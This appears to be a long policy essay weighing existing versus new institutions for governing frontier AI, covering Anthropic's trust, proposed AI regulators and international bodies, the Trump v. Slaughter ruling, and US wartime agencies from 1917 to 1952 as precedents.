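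The trust's clearest known achievement is appointing directors. Its choices include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and two executives, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who make up the board's safety and risk committee. The trust also advises the company's leaders. But nobody has yet seen it remove a director or overrule management in a serious dispute, and the Hamburg presentation describes it as never stress-tested. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

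The trustees' backgrounds also affect what the trust can do. In October its members were a global health expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this group looks suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. They may be very good at spotting a chief executive who misleads the board, but they would have to rely on experts, many of whom work for Anthropic, to judge whether a model is likely to escape human control.

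The trust should become more powerful once most of the founders have left, because their special votes will then disappear. That could take decades. If the forecasts that AGI will arrive soon are right, the founders will still be in charge when the most important decisions have to be made.

Even a strong trust could do little about competition, because its trustees can replace Anthropic's directors but have no power over OpenAI's. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic must automate AI research to keep up with its rivals, and will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

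### Modest reforms

Company law is easier to reform than the federal system for regulating AI, because Delaware's legislature amends its corporate statute almost every year. Fan and Nguyen propose that the law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. OpenAI and Anthropic already have one, so the requirement would mainly affect other developers and stop these two from abolishing theirs. A committee that could halt a release, as OpenAI's can, would be much more valuable than one that only received reports. Shareholders would be poorly suited to enforce a rule that protects everyone else, so lawmakers should let an attorney general enforce it.

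McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest encouraging better governance by giving companies with strong internal safeguards lighter regulation or preference for public contracts. In a more demanding version, every AI developer would need a federal charter, which a regulator could revoke for unsafe conduct. This would deal with competitors that have weaker safeguards, at least within the United States. But the two professors warn that an impressive corporate structure could lull regulators into doing too little.

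Another proposal is for the government to appoint one or a few directors, or observers without votes, to AI companies' boards. These officials would learn about a model's training and internal use long before its release. A misdirected government could abuse that access, so observers from an independent body would be safer than directors chosen by the White House.

Anthropic could make its structure more credible without any new law by publishing the trust agreement and announcing whenever the nominating committee blocks the trust's choice. The attorneys general may soon have another opportunity to influence OpenAI's structure. One expert told Fortune that if this structure lowers OpenAI's price when it goes public, the company may ask them to modify the 2025 agreement. They could refuse, or agree only if the Foundation shares fewer directors with the business.

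## The case for building new institutions

In 1870 the United States had about 53,000 miles of railway and no federal railway regulator. By 1887 it had about 150,000 miles, and the Supreme Court had just barred the states from setting rates for journeys that crossed their borders. Congress responded that year by creating the Interstate Commerce Commission, and later founded separate bodies for radio, the stock market and nuclear energy.

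Supporters of a new AI institution want Congress to create one. Export controls, liability and company law each cover part of what frontier developers do, but none was designed for AI. Supporters argue that the gaps between these laws will grow as AI improves, and that continuing to stretch old powers will make the gaps harder to close.

### Regulatory debt

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) uses the term "regulatory debt" for the problem that builds up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to a new technology.

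The idea comes from software. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shortcuts in code to borrowing, to explain to his boss why his team kept rewriting their financial software. A team that takes shortcuts can release its product sooner, but each later feature takes longer to add because it has to fit around them. Eventually the team has to stop adding features and rebuild the foundations, which programmers call refactoring.

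Whether rebuilding the law is worthwhile depends on how many more problems are coming. Suppose officials need a month to adapt old law to the first AI problem, and each later problem takes 20% longer than the one before. The first five problems take 7.4 months and the next five take 18.5. If officials instead spend a year rebuilding the law after the fifth problem, so that each new one again takes a month, the next five take 17 months including the rebuilding. Adapting the old law would be quicker if only four more problems were coming, at 13.4 months against 16, but AI will probably produce many more than five.

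The June directive to Anthropic shows how problems build up when agencies stretch existing law. To use export controls, the Commerce Department had to treat using a model as exporting it, although its own earlier opinions on cloud software supported the opposite reading. In its next order, the department must either repeat that doubtful reading or explain why it no longer applies, and cloud companies can no longer be sure that the old opinions protect them.

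Ramzanali and Lenhart think much of the debt is older than AI. Developers train models on data from the web and from data brokers, run them on cloud computers, and reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. Congress never dealt with the concentration and surveillance in those markets. They accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now, but think such rules would leave most of these problems untouched. They therefore want a new expert agency responsible for safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

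The analogy with software is imperfect. Programmers can run a rebuilt program beside the old one and switch back if it fails, but Congress cannot try out a statute this way, and it needs votes from people who like the old version. Some old law was also never a shortcut. Judges made negligence law general enough to cover both a drifting barge and a chatbot, so replacing it would not reduce any debt. The analogy also understates the problem in government, because programmers often have to live with their own shortcuts, while officials who stretch a power may leave long before anyone has to sort out the results.

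Cunningham thought some debt was reasonable if it got a working product out today. The same reasoning supports using an old legal power in an AI emergency, provided Congress repairs the law afterwards. Supporters of new institutions and supporters of a stopgap disagree about whether Congress ever will. Ramzanali and Lenhart's broad remedy could make a repair less likely, because a bill that covers competition and privacy as well as frontier safety will have many more opponents. Congress has debated a general privacy law for years without passing one.

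### Speed and cost

Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the Future* that it might be "quicker, cheaper and more effective" to build a new institution for the purpose than to spend time and political goodwill restructuring an old one. Large institutions struggle to adapt to new problems or abandon their established processes.

Stix concedes that in a sudden crisis, governments often use existing institutions because that is faster. Stix also acknowledges that new institutions are hard to change, so an early design mistake can constrain policy for years. The case for a purpose-built body is therefore strongest when a government has some time and a fairly clear idea of what the body should do.

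Money is a minor obstacle to building new institutions. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, estimated in *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019) that a new British department costs about £15 million to set up, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity while staff adjust. The total is up to roughly $65 million, which OpenAI and Anthropic take in about every six hours at their July rate.

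The time a new institution takes to work well can be a much bigger drawback. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government combined 22 agencies and about 170,000 staff in the Department of Homeland Security. President George W. Bush proposed the department in June 2002, Congress approved it that November, and most of the agencies joined in March 2003. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had already put the reorganisation on its list of high-risk programmes that January. Auditors did not give the department's full accounts a clean opinion until 2013. GAO gradually narrowed its concerns, but the department's IT and financial management were still on the list in February 2025, 22 years after GAO first listed the reorganisation.

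That argument applies more to merging large agencies than to founding a small one. A frontier AI regulator would oversee about five leading companies and could begin with a few hundred specialists. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a closer comparison. Congress created it in July 2010, and it opened a year later with powers taken from seven older agencies. Stix's claim about speed is plausible for such an agency, once Congress has passed the law.

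### What twenty jurisdictions have built

Governments without a frontier developer of their own have mostly chosen not to build new regulators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers read the laws, guidance, strategies and bills these governments had published by 30 July 2026. They recorded every provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents, and noted any of these subjects on which a full search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

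The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents, with only 22% in binding law. The documents name 144 bodies with a role in governing AI. Of these, 113 existed before they took up AI and 31 were created for it, including just nine dedicated AI regulators. This reliance on older bodies is only weak support for existing institutions, because it shows that governments find them convenient, not that they work.

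The figures on legal powers support the case for existing institutions more than the case for new ones. About 48% of the 144 bodies can enforce rules, but only four of the 31 AI bodies can, and one of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill. Nearly three in five of the older bodies therefore have enforcement powers, compared with about one in eight of the new ones.

Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can make developers change anything in response to what it finds. The others, including Britain's AI Security Institute, lack that power. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in a Korean statute, require the company that built a model to evaluate it. These findings strengthen the case for new legal duties, but not necessarily for new bodies, because a legislature could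 attach such duties to the evaluators it already has. The AI Office is a new unit inside an old institution, the European Commission, much as CAISI is in the US Commerce Department, but the AI Office has power over developers because a statute grants it.

Financial regulators provide the best evidence for relying on older bodies. None of the survey's five documents on AI in finance is a statute, yet a regulator's enforcement powers back 15 of their 21 provisions. A bank that ignores its supervisor's advice may put its licence at risk.

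Reporting duties written for other purposes cover an AI failure only if it causes the kind of event they were written for, which supports the case for new institutions. If a model fails without causing a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious payment, there may be no requirement to report it. Korea has a general AI law, but the country's only provision on reporting serious AI incidents is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

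The researchers examined what documents require, not what happens in practice or whether a body has enough staff. Practice can differ greatly from the documents. A Japanese expert told them, for example, that companies there treat a ministry's guidance as an order even when it has no legal force. The findings also apply poorly to the United States, because none of these governments can license a frontier developer at home.

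### An expert federal agency

In 2023 US Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act, which would have created a five-member commission to regulate large online platforms. A Star Tribune editorial that year cited the bill as a starting point and called a dedicated watchdog inevitable. It considered the cost trivial within the federal budget, but warned that industry could capture the agency. A specialised agency may be more exposed to capture than a general one, since its staff deal with the same few companies every day and may hope to work for them later.

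A new agency would still depend on existing laws and institutions. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would govern how it made rules, and judges would interpret its statute without deferring to the agency's reading. The Senate would confirm its leaders, and Congress would probably set its budget each year.

One traditional reason for creating a separate commission was to limit the White House's control over it. Congress did this by letting the president dismiss commissioners only for a good reason, which at the FTC meant "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was more like that of a court or a legislature than the executive.

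In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from being removed without cause. The ruling almost certainly ends the same protection at many other commissions, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026).

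The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises part of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three activities that the Court regards as executive: making binding rules for private parties, judging cases within the agency and suing on the government's behalf. An agency that licensed models or ordered a developer to stop a release would do at least one of these. Congress can still create such an agency, but it can no longer protect the agency's leaders from dismissal at will.

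The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided five to four on the same day, it refused to let the president remove Lisa Cook, a member of the bank's board, while her lawsuit continued. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the majority placed the bank outside the executive power and stressed the long American tradition of keeping central banking away from politics. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only monetary policy should get this exemption. A new AI agency could not cite a similar tradition of independence from politics.

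The leaders of a body that only tested models and published the results might still qualify for protection from being fired, because the body would not give orders. But it would be as powerless as most of the evaluation bodies in the survey. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving an AI body power and giving its leaders job security.

The Congressional Research Service suggests procedural limits as a partial substitute. If the president's party holds three of a commission's five seats and any order needs four votes, at least one member from the other party must agree, which makes it harder to punish a company for criticising the president. But the president could dismiss both of the other party's members, as happened at the FTC, and the remaining three could not issue any orders. The rule would therefore give the president an easy way to protect a favoured company from regulation.

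The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows what can happen to an agency whose director has no protection from dismissal. The Supreme Court removed that protection in 2020, and in February 2025 an acting director whom President Trump had just appointed told the staff to stop work. The ruling in *Slaughter* thus weakens one of the best arguments for a new federal agency, that it could replace a misdirected institution with an independent one. The ruling makes little difference to the main bills in Congress, because they would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose leaders never had such protection.

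### A self-regulatory body

An AI regulator outside the government could have leaders whom the president doesn't directly control. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a regulator, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). According to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026), AI companies would fund the body, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it. It would review models before release and coordinate the industry's response to serious risks. Hassabis regards today's AI-assisted hacking as an early warning of biological and nuclear dangers.

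A private body can pay more than the civil service and update its tests without waiting for Congress. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the idea. But Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg criticised the idea of a national regulator in a private conversation with President Trump.

FINRA depends on an older public institution, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves its rules and reviews its decisions. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that it enforces federal statutes as well as standards written by the industry. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI equivalent that could stop a company would also need a public supervisor and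 a statute, and neither exists. The Commerce Department is the most obvious candidate for supervisor.

Critics doubt that FINRA itself works well. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC behind it, and expects an AI version without such backing to be weaker. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts self-regulation only as a small part of a wider system. FINRA can also risk offending one firm because it oversees more than 3,000. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget, so offending one would be riskier.

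SEC supervision can also exempt agreements among competitors from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC authority over them. A supervised AI body might similarly let developers agree on a slower pace, which they can't do today without antitrust risk.

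The model is also only partly protected from the effects of *Slaughter*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the SEC among the agencies whose structure the ruling would upset. A president who could dismiss the supervisor's leaders at will would still have considerable influence over the private body they oversee.

### Competing private overseers

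*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that several private bodies set standards for AI developers. The government would authorise and oversee these bodies, and developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that met its body's standards would gain protection from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball expects a central regulator to adapt too slowly, and wants different methods to compete because nobody yet knows which will work.

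These bodies would examine the whole company instead of individual models. Ball favors this because definitions of a frontier model go out of date quickly. Many thresholds based on the computing power used in initial training, for instance, missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from later training. Examining companies would also include models used only internally, which export controls barely cover.

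Ball's scheme depends on tort law, since protection from lawsuits is valuable only if lawsuits are a real threat. Suppose certification costs a developer $30 million a year. A developer that expects to pay $100 million a year in damages for misuse will join, but it will stay out if courts usually blame the hacker and it expects to pay only $10 million. The developers most likely to avoid certification would be those whose harms are hardest to trace.

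Competition could also reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the top ratings proved worthless. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but they depend on a government competent enough to notice it. The protection would also stop some victims from recovering damages. California's SB 813 started from a similar bargain.

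### International bodies

National regulators cannot control AI models built in other countries, so some researchers want international bodies as well. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutional models and leaves open whether governments should create new bodies or adapt existing ones.

| Proposed body | Main job | Precedents | Main difficulty |
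|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Thin research and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards and perhaps check compliance | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Financial Action Task Force | Getting countries to join and keeping up with AI |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Spread access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Sharing benefits without spreading dangerous abilities |
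| AI Safety Project | Conduct joint safety research | CERN | Getting access to companies' models |

The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests that an AI inspectorate would take years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and it was founded in July 1957. Most countries had no duty to accept inspections of all their nuclear material until after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The agency relies on national authorities to account for that material, and on the UN Security Council to deal with countries that cheat. An AI inspectorate would need national regulators with the right to enter data centres and examine training runs. The United States does not yet have such a regulator.

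A research body modelled on CERN would be easier to agree on because it would not police anyone. Like CERN, it would need a treaty and funding from national science budgets, but it would also need developers to share their models. Ho and colleagues warn that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, was much quicker to start. The G7 founded it in July 1989, and it issued 40 recommendations the following April. It has no founding treaty, its secretariat sits within the OECD, and governments apply its standards through their own laws and bank supervisors. It pressures countries with weak controls by listing them publicly. A new international body can evidently start work within a year if existing institutions do most of the enforcement.

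Speed matters because inspectors can monitor AI most easily while training it still requires huge data centres. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, if a new agency took as long to set up as the IAEA did, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $16 million by the time the agency opened, and far more organisations could afford to build one.

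## Wartime agencies, 1917 to 1952

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year to open and the International Atomic Energy Agency almost four, but governments founded both in peacetime. During the two world wars and the Korean War, the United States had to create agencies much faster. Six questions help to compare them:

1. How many months passed between the event that made the agency necessary and the point at which it worked properly?
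2. Did its powers come from an old law or a new one?
3. Where did it find its staff?
4. Was its job to get people to produce something, or to restrain them?
5. What went wrong?
6. Did the government wind it up afterwards?

For AI, the difference between encouraging production and restraining it matters most. An agency that wants more tanks can pay manufacturers to build them, but a regulator of frontier models would mostly ask companies to do less than they want.

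The Bureau of the Budget's official history, *The United States at War* (1946), is the fullest account of the Second World War agencies. It deserves some caution because the government was judging its own work.

### The War Industries Board

After the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, the Army's supply bureaus and the Navy were soon bidding against each other for the same goods. The Wilson administration created the War Industries Board that July to bring some order. *Acquisition in World War II* lists contracting and setting production priorities among its responsibilities, but at first the Board could only advise, and the Army and Navy went on placing their own contracts. Its legal basis was a short passage in the Army Appropriation Act of 1916 that created the Council of National Defense, made up of six cabinet secretaries. The Board was one of the council's committees.

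The War Industries Board's first two chairmen left within six months. By January 1918 the eastern railways were so congested, and coal so short, that the government closed most factories east of the Mississippi for five days. In March President Wilson put the financier Bernard Baruch in charge and gave the chairman the final decision on most questions. The Board was then in working order, 11 months after the United States entered the war and eight months before the war ended. In May Congress passed the Overman Act, which let the president rearrange executive agencies during the war, and Wilson used it to make the Board independent.

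Baruch ranked orders by urgency, and a company that refused to cooperate could be left short of coal, steel or railway wagons. But the historian Robert Cuff showed in *The War Industries Board* (1973) that much of the work was bargaining, often between businessmen inside and outside the government. The results came late. According to a War Department summary from 1919, American factories had made little more than 100 of the about 2,250 artillery pieces that the American army used at the front.

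Wilson wound up the Board at the end of 1918, seven weeks after the armistice. Congress left the 1916 act on the books.

### From seven advisers to the War Production Board

That act became useful again in May 1940, when Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium and France. President Roosevelt needed an organisation to direct rearmament but did not want a fight in Congress in an election year. *Preparing for Defense*, a chapter of the official history, describes how he revived an advisory commission that the 1916 act allowed. He said a new law would take "weeks and months and a great deal of pro and con discussion" and probably end in much the same place. Eighteen days after the German attack, he announced seven advisers, for materials, production, employment, farm products, transport, prices and consumers. He compared them to the boards he had dealt with as a Navy official in 1917. Those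 boards knew which firms had room for another order but built nothing themselves.

A 1939 reorganisation order had provided for an "office for emergency management" if a national emergency threatened. Roosevelt activated it in May 1940, and most of the later war agencies began as units of it. *Emergency War Agencies*, part of a government manual, describes the office as mainly a framework. This framework let him create many agencies by executive order. Under Winter and Bullock's proposal of radical optionality, governments would prepare for AI in a similar way.

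The seven advisers had no chairman and could not give orders. In January 1941 Roosevelt moved their production work to an Office of Production Management with two heads, one from General Motors and one from a clothing workers' union. In August he put a priorities board above it. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense* (1946) runs until October 1941, so the advisers kept meeting for nine months after losing their main job.

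In January 1942, almost six weeks after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt replaced the office and the priorities board with the War Production Board. Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, alone held all its powers. He kept most of the existing staff and machinery because he feared losing momentum, according to another chapter, *Defensive War*. He also let the Army and Navy keep buying weapons, although he had the power to take this over. He told a Senate committee that a separate buying office could not have recruited the people it needed without exposing them to heavy criticism, because most of them would have come from companies that wanted the contracts.

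Leaving the buying to the armed services kept production moving, but Nelson lost control of how much they ordered. *Full Tide of War* reports that in January the services' programmes for 1942 came to $60 billion, when the Board thought about $40 billion was feasible. Scores of production lines stopped briefly that summer and autumn because materials ran out. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

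### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The government had begun by giving military orders priority ratings that determined which were filled first. This failed once too many orders had the highest rating. If a mill can make 100 tons of steel and the Army, the Navy and the merchant shipbuilders each hold a top-rated order for 50, the ratings do not show which order to leave unfilled. In 1942 the Board tried allotting metal directly to about 10,000 large contractors, but the Army and some industrialists called that unworkable.

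In November Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had chaired a joint Army and Navy supply board, announced a replacement called the Controlled Materials Plan. It borrowed from Britain's system for allocating steel, and British advisers flew over to help design it. The plan had four steps:

1. Every quarter, each "claimant" told the Board how much steel, copper and aluminium its programmes required. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted 14 claimants, among them the Army, the Navy, the foreign aid programme and an office that represented civilians.
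2. A committee at the Board compared the claims with the expected supply and cut them until they fitted.
3. Each claimant received a fixed amount of each metal and divided it among its main contractors.
4. Each contractor passed part of its share to its suppliers, who did the same with theirs.

In the mill example, the committee might give the Army 40 tons, the Navy 35 and the shipbuilders 25. The Navy would then have to decide which of its ships could wait. Under the ratings, the mill's managers had in effect made that decision, although they knew nothing about naval strategy.

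The Board controlled only three metals at first, but nearly every weapon contained at least one of them, so it could steer most of the war economy without regulating thousands of products. Proposals to govern AI through the supply of advanced chips rely on the same principle.

The plan took full effect in July 1943, 19 months after Pearl Harbor. Even then, a ship with plenty of steel could still be waiting for valves. Charles Wilson, the head of General Electric, oversaw a separate system for scheduling parts. He and Eberstadt fought over the Board's industry divisions, which both needed, until Nelson asked Eberstadt to resign in February 1943, weeks before the plan began.

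The plan does not explain the fastest growth in output. *Assaying the Record*, the last chapter of the official history, reports that war production rose fourfold in 1942 and peaked in 1944 at ten times its 1941 level. The clumsier system was evidently good enough while the country still had idle factories and workers, and careful allocation became essential once it ran out of them. The historian Alan Gropman writes in *Industrial Mobilization* that American output was no "miracle" for a country with such abundant materials, a large skilled workforce and an ocean on each side. The Board closed in November 1945.

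### Research by contract

Scientific research started much faster. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, persuaded Roosevelt to create a National Defense Research Committee, again under the 1916 act. A year later it became part of a larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Critics called the committee an end run around the military's own channels, and Bush agreed in his memoirs that this was "exactly what it was."

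OSRD left most scientists where they already worked and signed contracts with their employers. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, whose studies include *America, Jump-Started* (2023), count more than 2,200 contracts worth over $500 million. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was the largest contractor. Its Radiation Laboratory opened in late 1940, about six months after the German attack in the west, and grew to almost 4,000 staff. It developed much of the radar the Allies used. Other contractors worked on shells that exploded when they came near their target and on mass-producing penicillin.

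A drawback of the method was that the money went mainly to institutions that were already strong. Gross and Sampat found that the places that did the most wartime research were still producing more patents in the same fields decades later. This was good for those places, but OSRD had chosen them to win a war quickly, without much thought for where American science would be done in the long term.

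A government short of AI testers could copy OSRD and hire university teams by contract. Unlike Bush, it would find that many of the people who best understand the technology, frontier models, work for the companies that the tests are meant to check. Bush's contractors were also paid to do research they wanted to do. OSRD closed at the end of 1947, and Congress did not create the National Science Foundation, the permanent science agency Bush had recommended, until 1950.

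### Price control

The Office of Price Administration (OPA) had a job much closer to regulating AI, since it had to stop millions of sellers from charging what buyers would pay. Leon Henderson, one of Roosevelt's seven advisers, began in 1940 by asking businesses to hold prices down voluntarily. During 1941 the cost of living rose by almost 1% a month. According to *Fighting Inflation*, without real penalties, businessmen who cooperated were worse off than those who refused. Voluntary AI commitments also lack real penalties, so they have the same weakness.

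The administration sent Congress a price control bill in July 1941, and Roosevelt signed it on 30 January 1942. Officials had kept the work away from the Department of Agriculture because they thought agencies responsible for production came to identify with producers. Lawmakers who want to move AI testing out of the Commerce Department make much the same argument. But using a separate agency did not prevent the farm lobby from influencing price controls. Even after Pearl Harbor, Congress barred ceilings on farm goods until their prices had passed several thresholds. One was 110% of "parity", the price that would restore farmers' purchasing power of 1909 to 1914. Congress also gave the Agriculture Secretary a veto over these ceilings.

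In April 1942 OPA froze the prices of most consumer goods at the highest price each seller had charged in March. The order was more than a new agency could manage. OPA's lawyers and price officials had equal standing and could spend months on a single disagreement, and shopkeepers found the resulting rules hard to understand. OPA's *Third Quarterly Report for the Period Ended October 31, 1942* says the freeze had stopped the spiral of wages and costs only temporarily.

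Congress closed the largest gaps that October by tightening control of farm prices and extending the scheme to wages. In April 1943 Roosevelt ordered officials to refuse almost all further price and wage increases. By then OPA had more than 5,000 local boards, staffed mainly by volunteers, which handed out ration coupons and handled complaints from neighbours. From that spring until the end of the war, the official consumer price index rose less than 2% a year. The historian Andrew Elrod, in the LPE Project's *Full Employment without Inflation*, gives an average of 3.3% a year from 1942 to January 1946.

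Those figures somewhat overstate OPA's success. The index missed many hidden increases, such as thinner cloth sold at the old price or payments under the counter. When the government removed most controls in the second half of 1946, consumer prices rose by about 15% in six months, so the controls had only postponed some of the inflation. Postponing it until after the war was still a considerable achievement, and OPA had prices under control about 16 months after Pearl Harbor.

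### Yakus and the right to challenge a rule

Evasion was worst in the meat industry. OPA capped what packers could charge for beef but not what farmers could charge for cattle. *Yakus and the Administrative State* (Conde and Greve, 2019) describes how rising cattle prices left small packers to choose between breaking the law and going out of business. A large black market developed. In February 1943, a Boston grand jury indicted Albert Yakus, the president of a packing company, for selling beef above the ceiling.

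Yakus wanted to argue at trial that the ceiling was unlawful, but the statute did not allow this. A seller who objected to a regulation had to protest to OPA within 60 days, and could then appeal to a special Emergency Court of Appeals. A judge trying a criminal case had to treat the regulation as valid. In March 1944 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three in *Yakus v. United States*, and Yakus went to jail. The Court ruled that Congress had not handed too much of its power to OPA, and that Yakus should have used the protest procedure.

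*Fighting Inflation* defends the procedure as fundamentally sound, although OPA was slow to answer the many protests it received. Conde and Greve think it offered only a "mirage of fairness". The procedure had a practical justification, since without it trial judges across the country could have suspended the same price ceiling in some districts and enforced it in others. But it also allowed a man to go to prison under a rule that no court had examined. A better design would have kept the single court and let defendants challenge the rule there before conviction.

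*Yakus* sometimes helps people who want a strong executive, but it gives little support for stretching old laws. In that case, Congress had debated price control for six months, created an agency for it and told the administrator which prices to consider. The Commerce Department had no comparable instruction from Congress for its June 2026 directive to Anthropic.

OPA was gone by mid-1947. The court, though meant to be temporary, lasted much longer, and its records in Gale's *Price Control in the Courts* run to 1961.

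### The atomic bomb and the commission that inherited it

The Manhattan Project drew more on existing institutions than its reputation suggests. OSRD paid for much of the early research, and in the summer of 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers, which dates from 1802, created a new district to build the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had just overseen the construction of the Pentagon, took charge in September, nine months after Pearl Harbor. He relied on the Army's power to buy land and sign contracts, and on organisations such as DuPont and the University of California. The project tested its first bomb less than three years after he took charge.

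The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for. Officials hid it in the Army's budget and had told only seven legislators about the project by mid-1944. Harry Truman, who chaired the Senate committee on war spending, agreed in 1943 not to investigate. He received a full briefing only in April 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president. Soviet intelligence had several spies inside the project and knew far more about it than Congress did.

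This secrecy also harmed later law. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to cooperate on the bomb. Legislators who didn't know about the agreement wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended nearly all sharing with Britain, and the British built their own bomb. If the US government keeps its dealings with AI developers secret, Congress may likewise legislate without knowing what officials and companies have promised each other.

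Scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against the first bill, which would have let serving military officers help run the atomic programme. In August 1946 Truman signed a version that put civilians in charge. A five-member Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947, 17 months after Hiroshima. The act required it to keep a new joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". The commissioners inherited the wartime bomb project's laboratories and contractors, but found that many scientists had left and few bombs were ready to use.

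The handover shows that Congress can replace a secret emergency organisation with a statutory one in a year and a half, though the war was over and the bomb was public knowledge, which helped. The commission's conflicting duties became a serious flaw after 1954, when a new law required it to promote civilian nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, largely because of this conflict.

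### The removal of Japanese Americans

On 19 February 1942 Roosevelt signed an executive order that let the Army exclude anyone from areas it chose. The commander on the West Coast used it against everyone of Japanese ancestry. In March, after almost no debate, Congress made it a crime to disobey the exclusion orders, and the removals began the same month. The Census Bureau had supplied figures showing where Japanese Americans lived. The Army guarded the trains. A new War Relocation Authority, created inside the same emergency office as the War Production Board, ran ten inland camps. Together they imprisoned about 120,000 people without charges or trials, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens.

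J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, thought mass removal unnecessary, and the Attorney General, Francis Biddle, objected before giving way. In December 1944, nine months after *Yakus*, the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in *Korematsu v. United States*. A federal judge found in the 1980s that the government had withheld from the courts evidence that undermined the Army's case. A federal commission concluded in 1983 that the causes of the exclusion were "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each survivor $20,000.

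The removal of Japanese Americans in 1942 is the worst case for the argument that tested institutions hold up better under strain. The agencies involved were quick, competent and obedient, and their competence made the wrong larger. Prejudice and fear, which much of the public shared, misdirected them, rather than capture by a company or a president's grudge. Congress and the courts, the two old institutions best placed to stop the removals, approved them. Delay would have given people time to object, but that spring those being removed often had about a week to dispose of their homes and businesses.

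### Korea and the limits of presidential power

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and Congress passed the Defense Production Act 11 weeks later. Congress could move quickly because the act reused statutes from the Second World War (Baker 2021, *A DPA for the 21st Century*). The act originally had seven parts, and Congress has since repealed the four that dealt with seizing property, prices and wages, labour disputes, and credit. Most of the remaining powers help the government get things made, which is one reason the act is an awkward basis for restraining AI developers today.

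The Commerce Department housed a new National Production Authority, which brought back the Controlled Materials Plan. According to Time, the plan was due to start on 1 July 1951 and replace a tangle of stopgap priorities. Officials needed a year after the invasion of South Korea to reach that point, even though they had a tested design and could call on people who had run it before.

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. Baker counts 53 renewals by 2021, so this sunset clause has made Congress revisit the law often but has never ended it.

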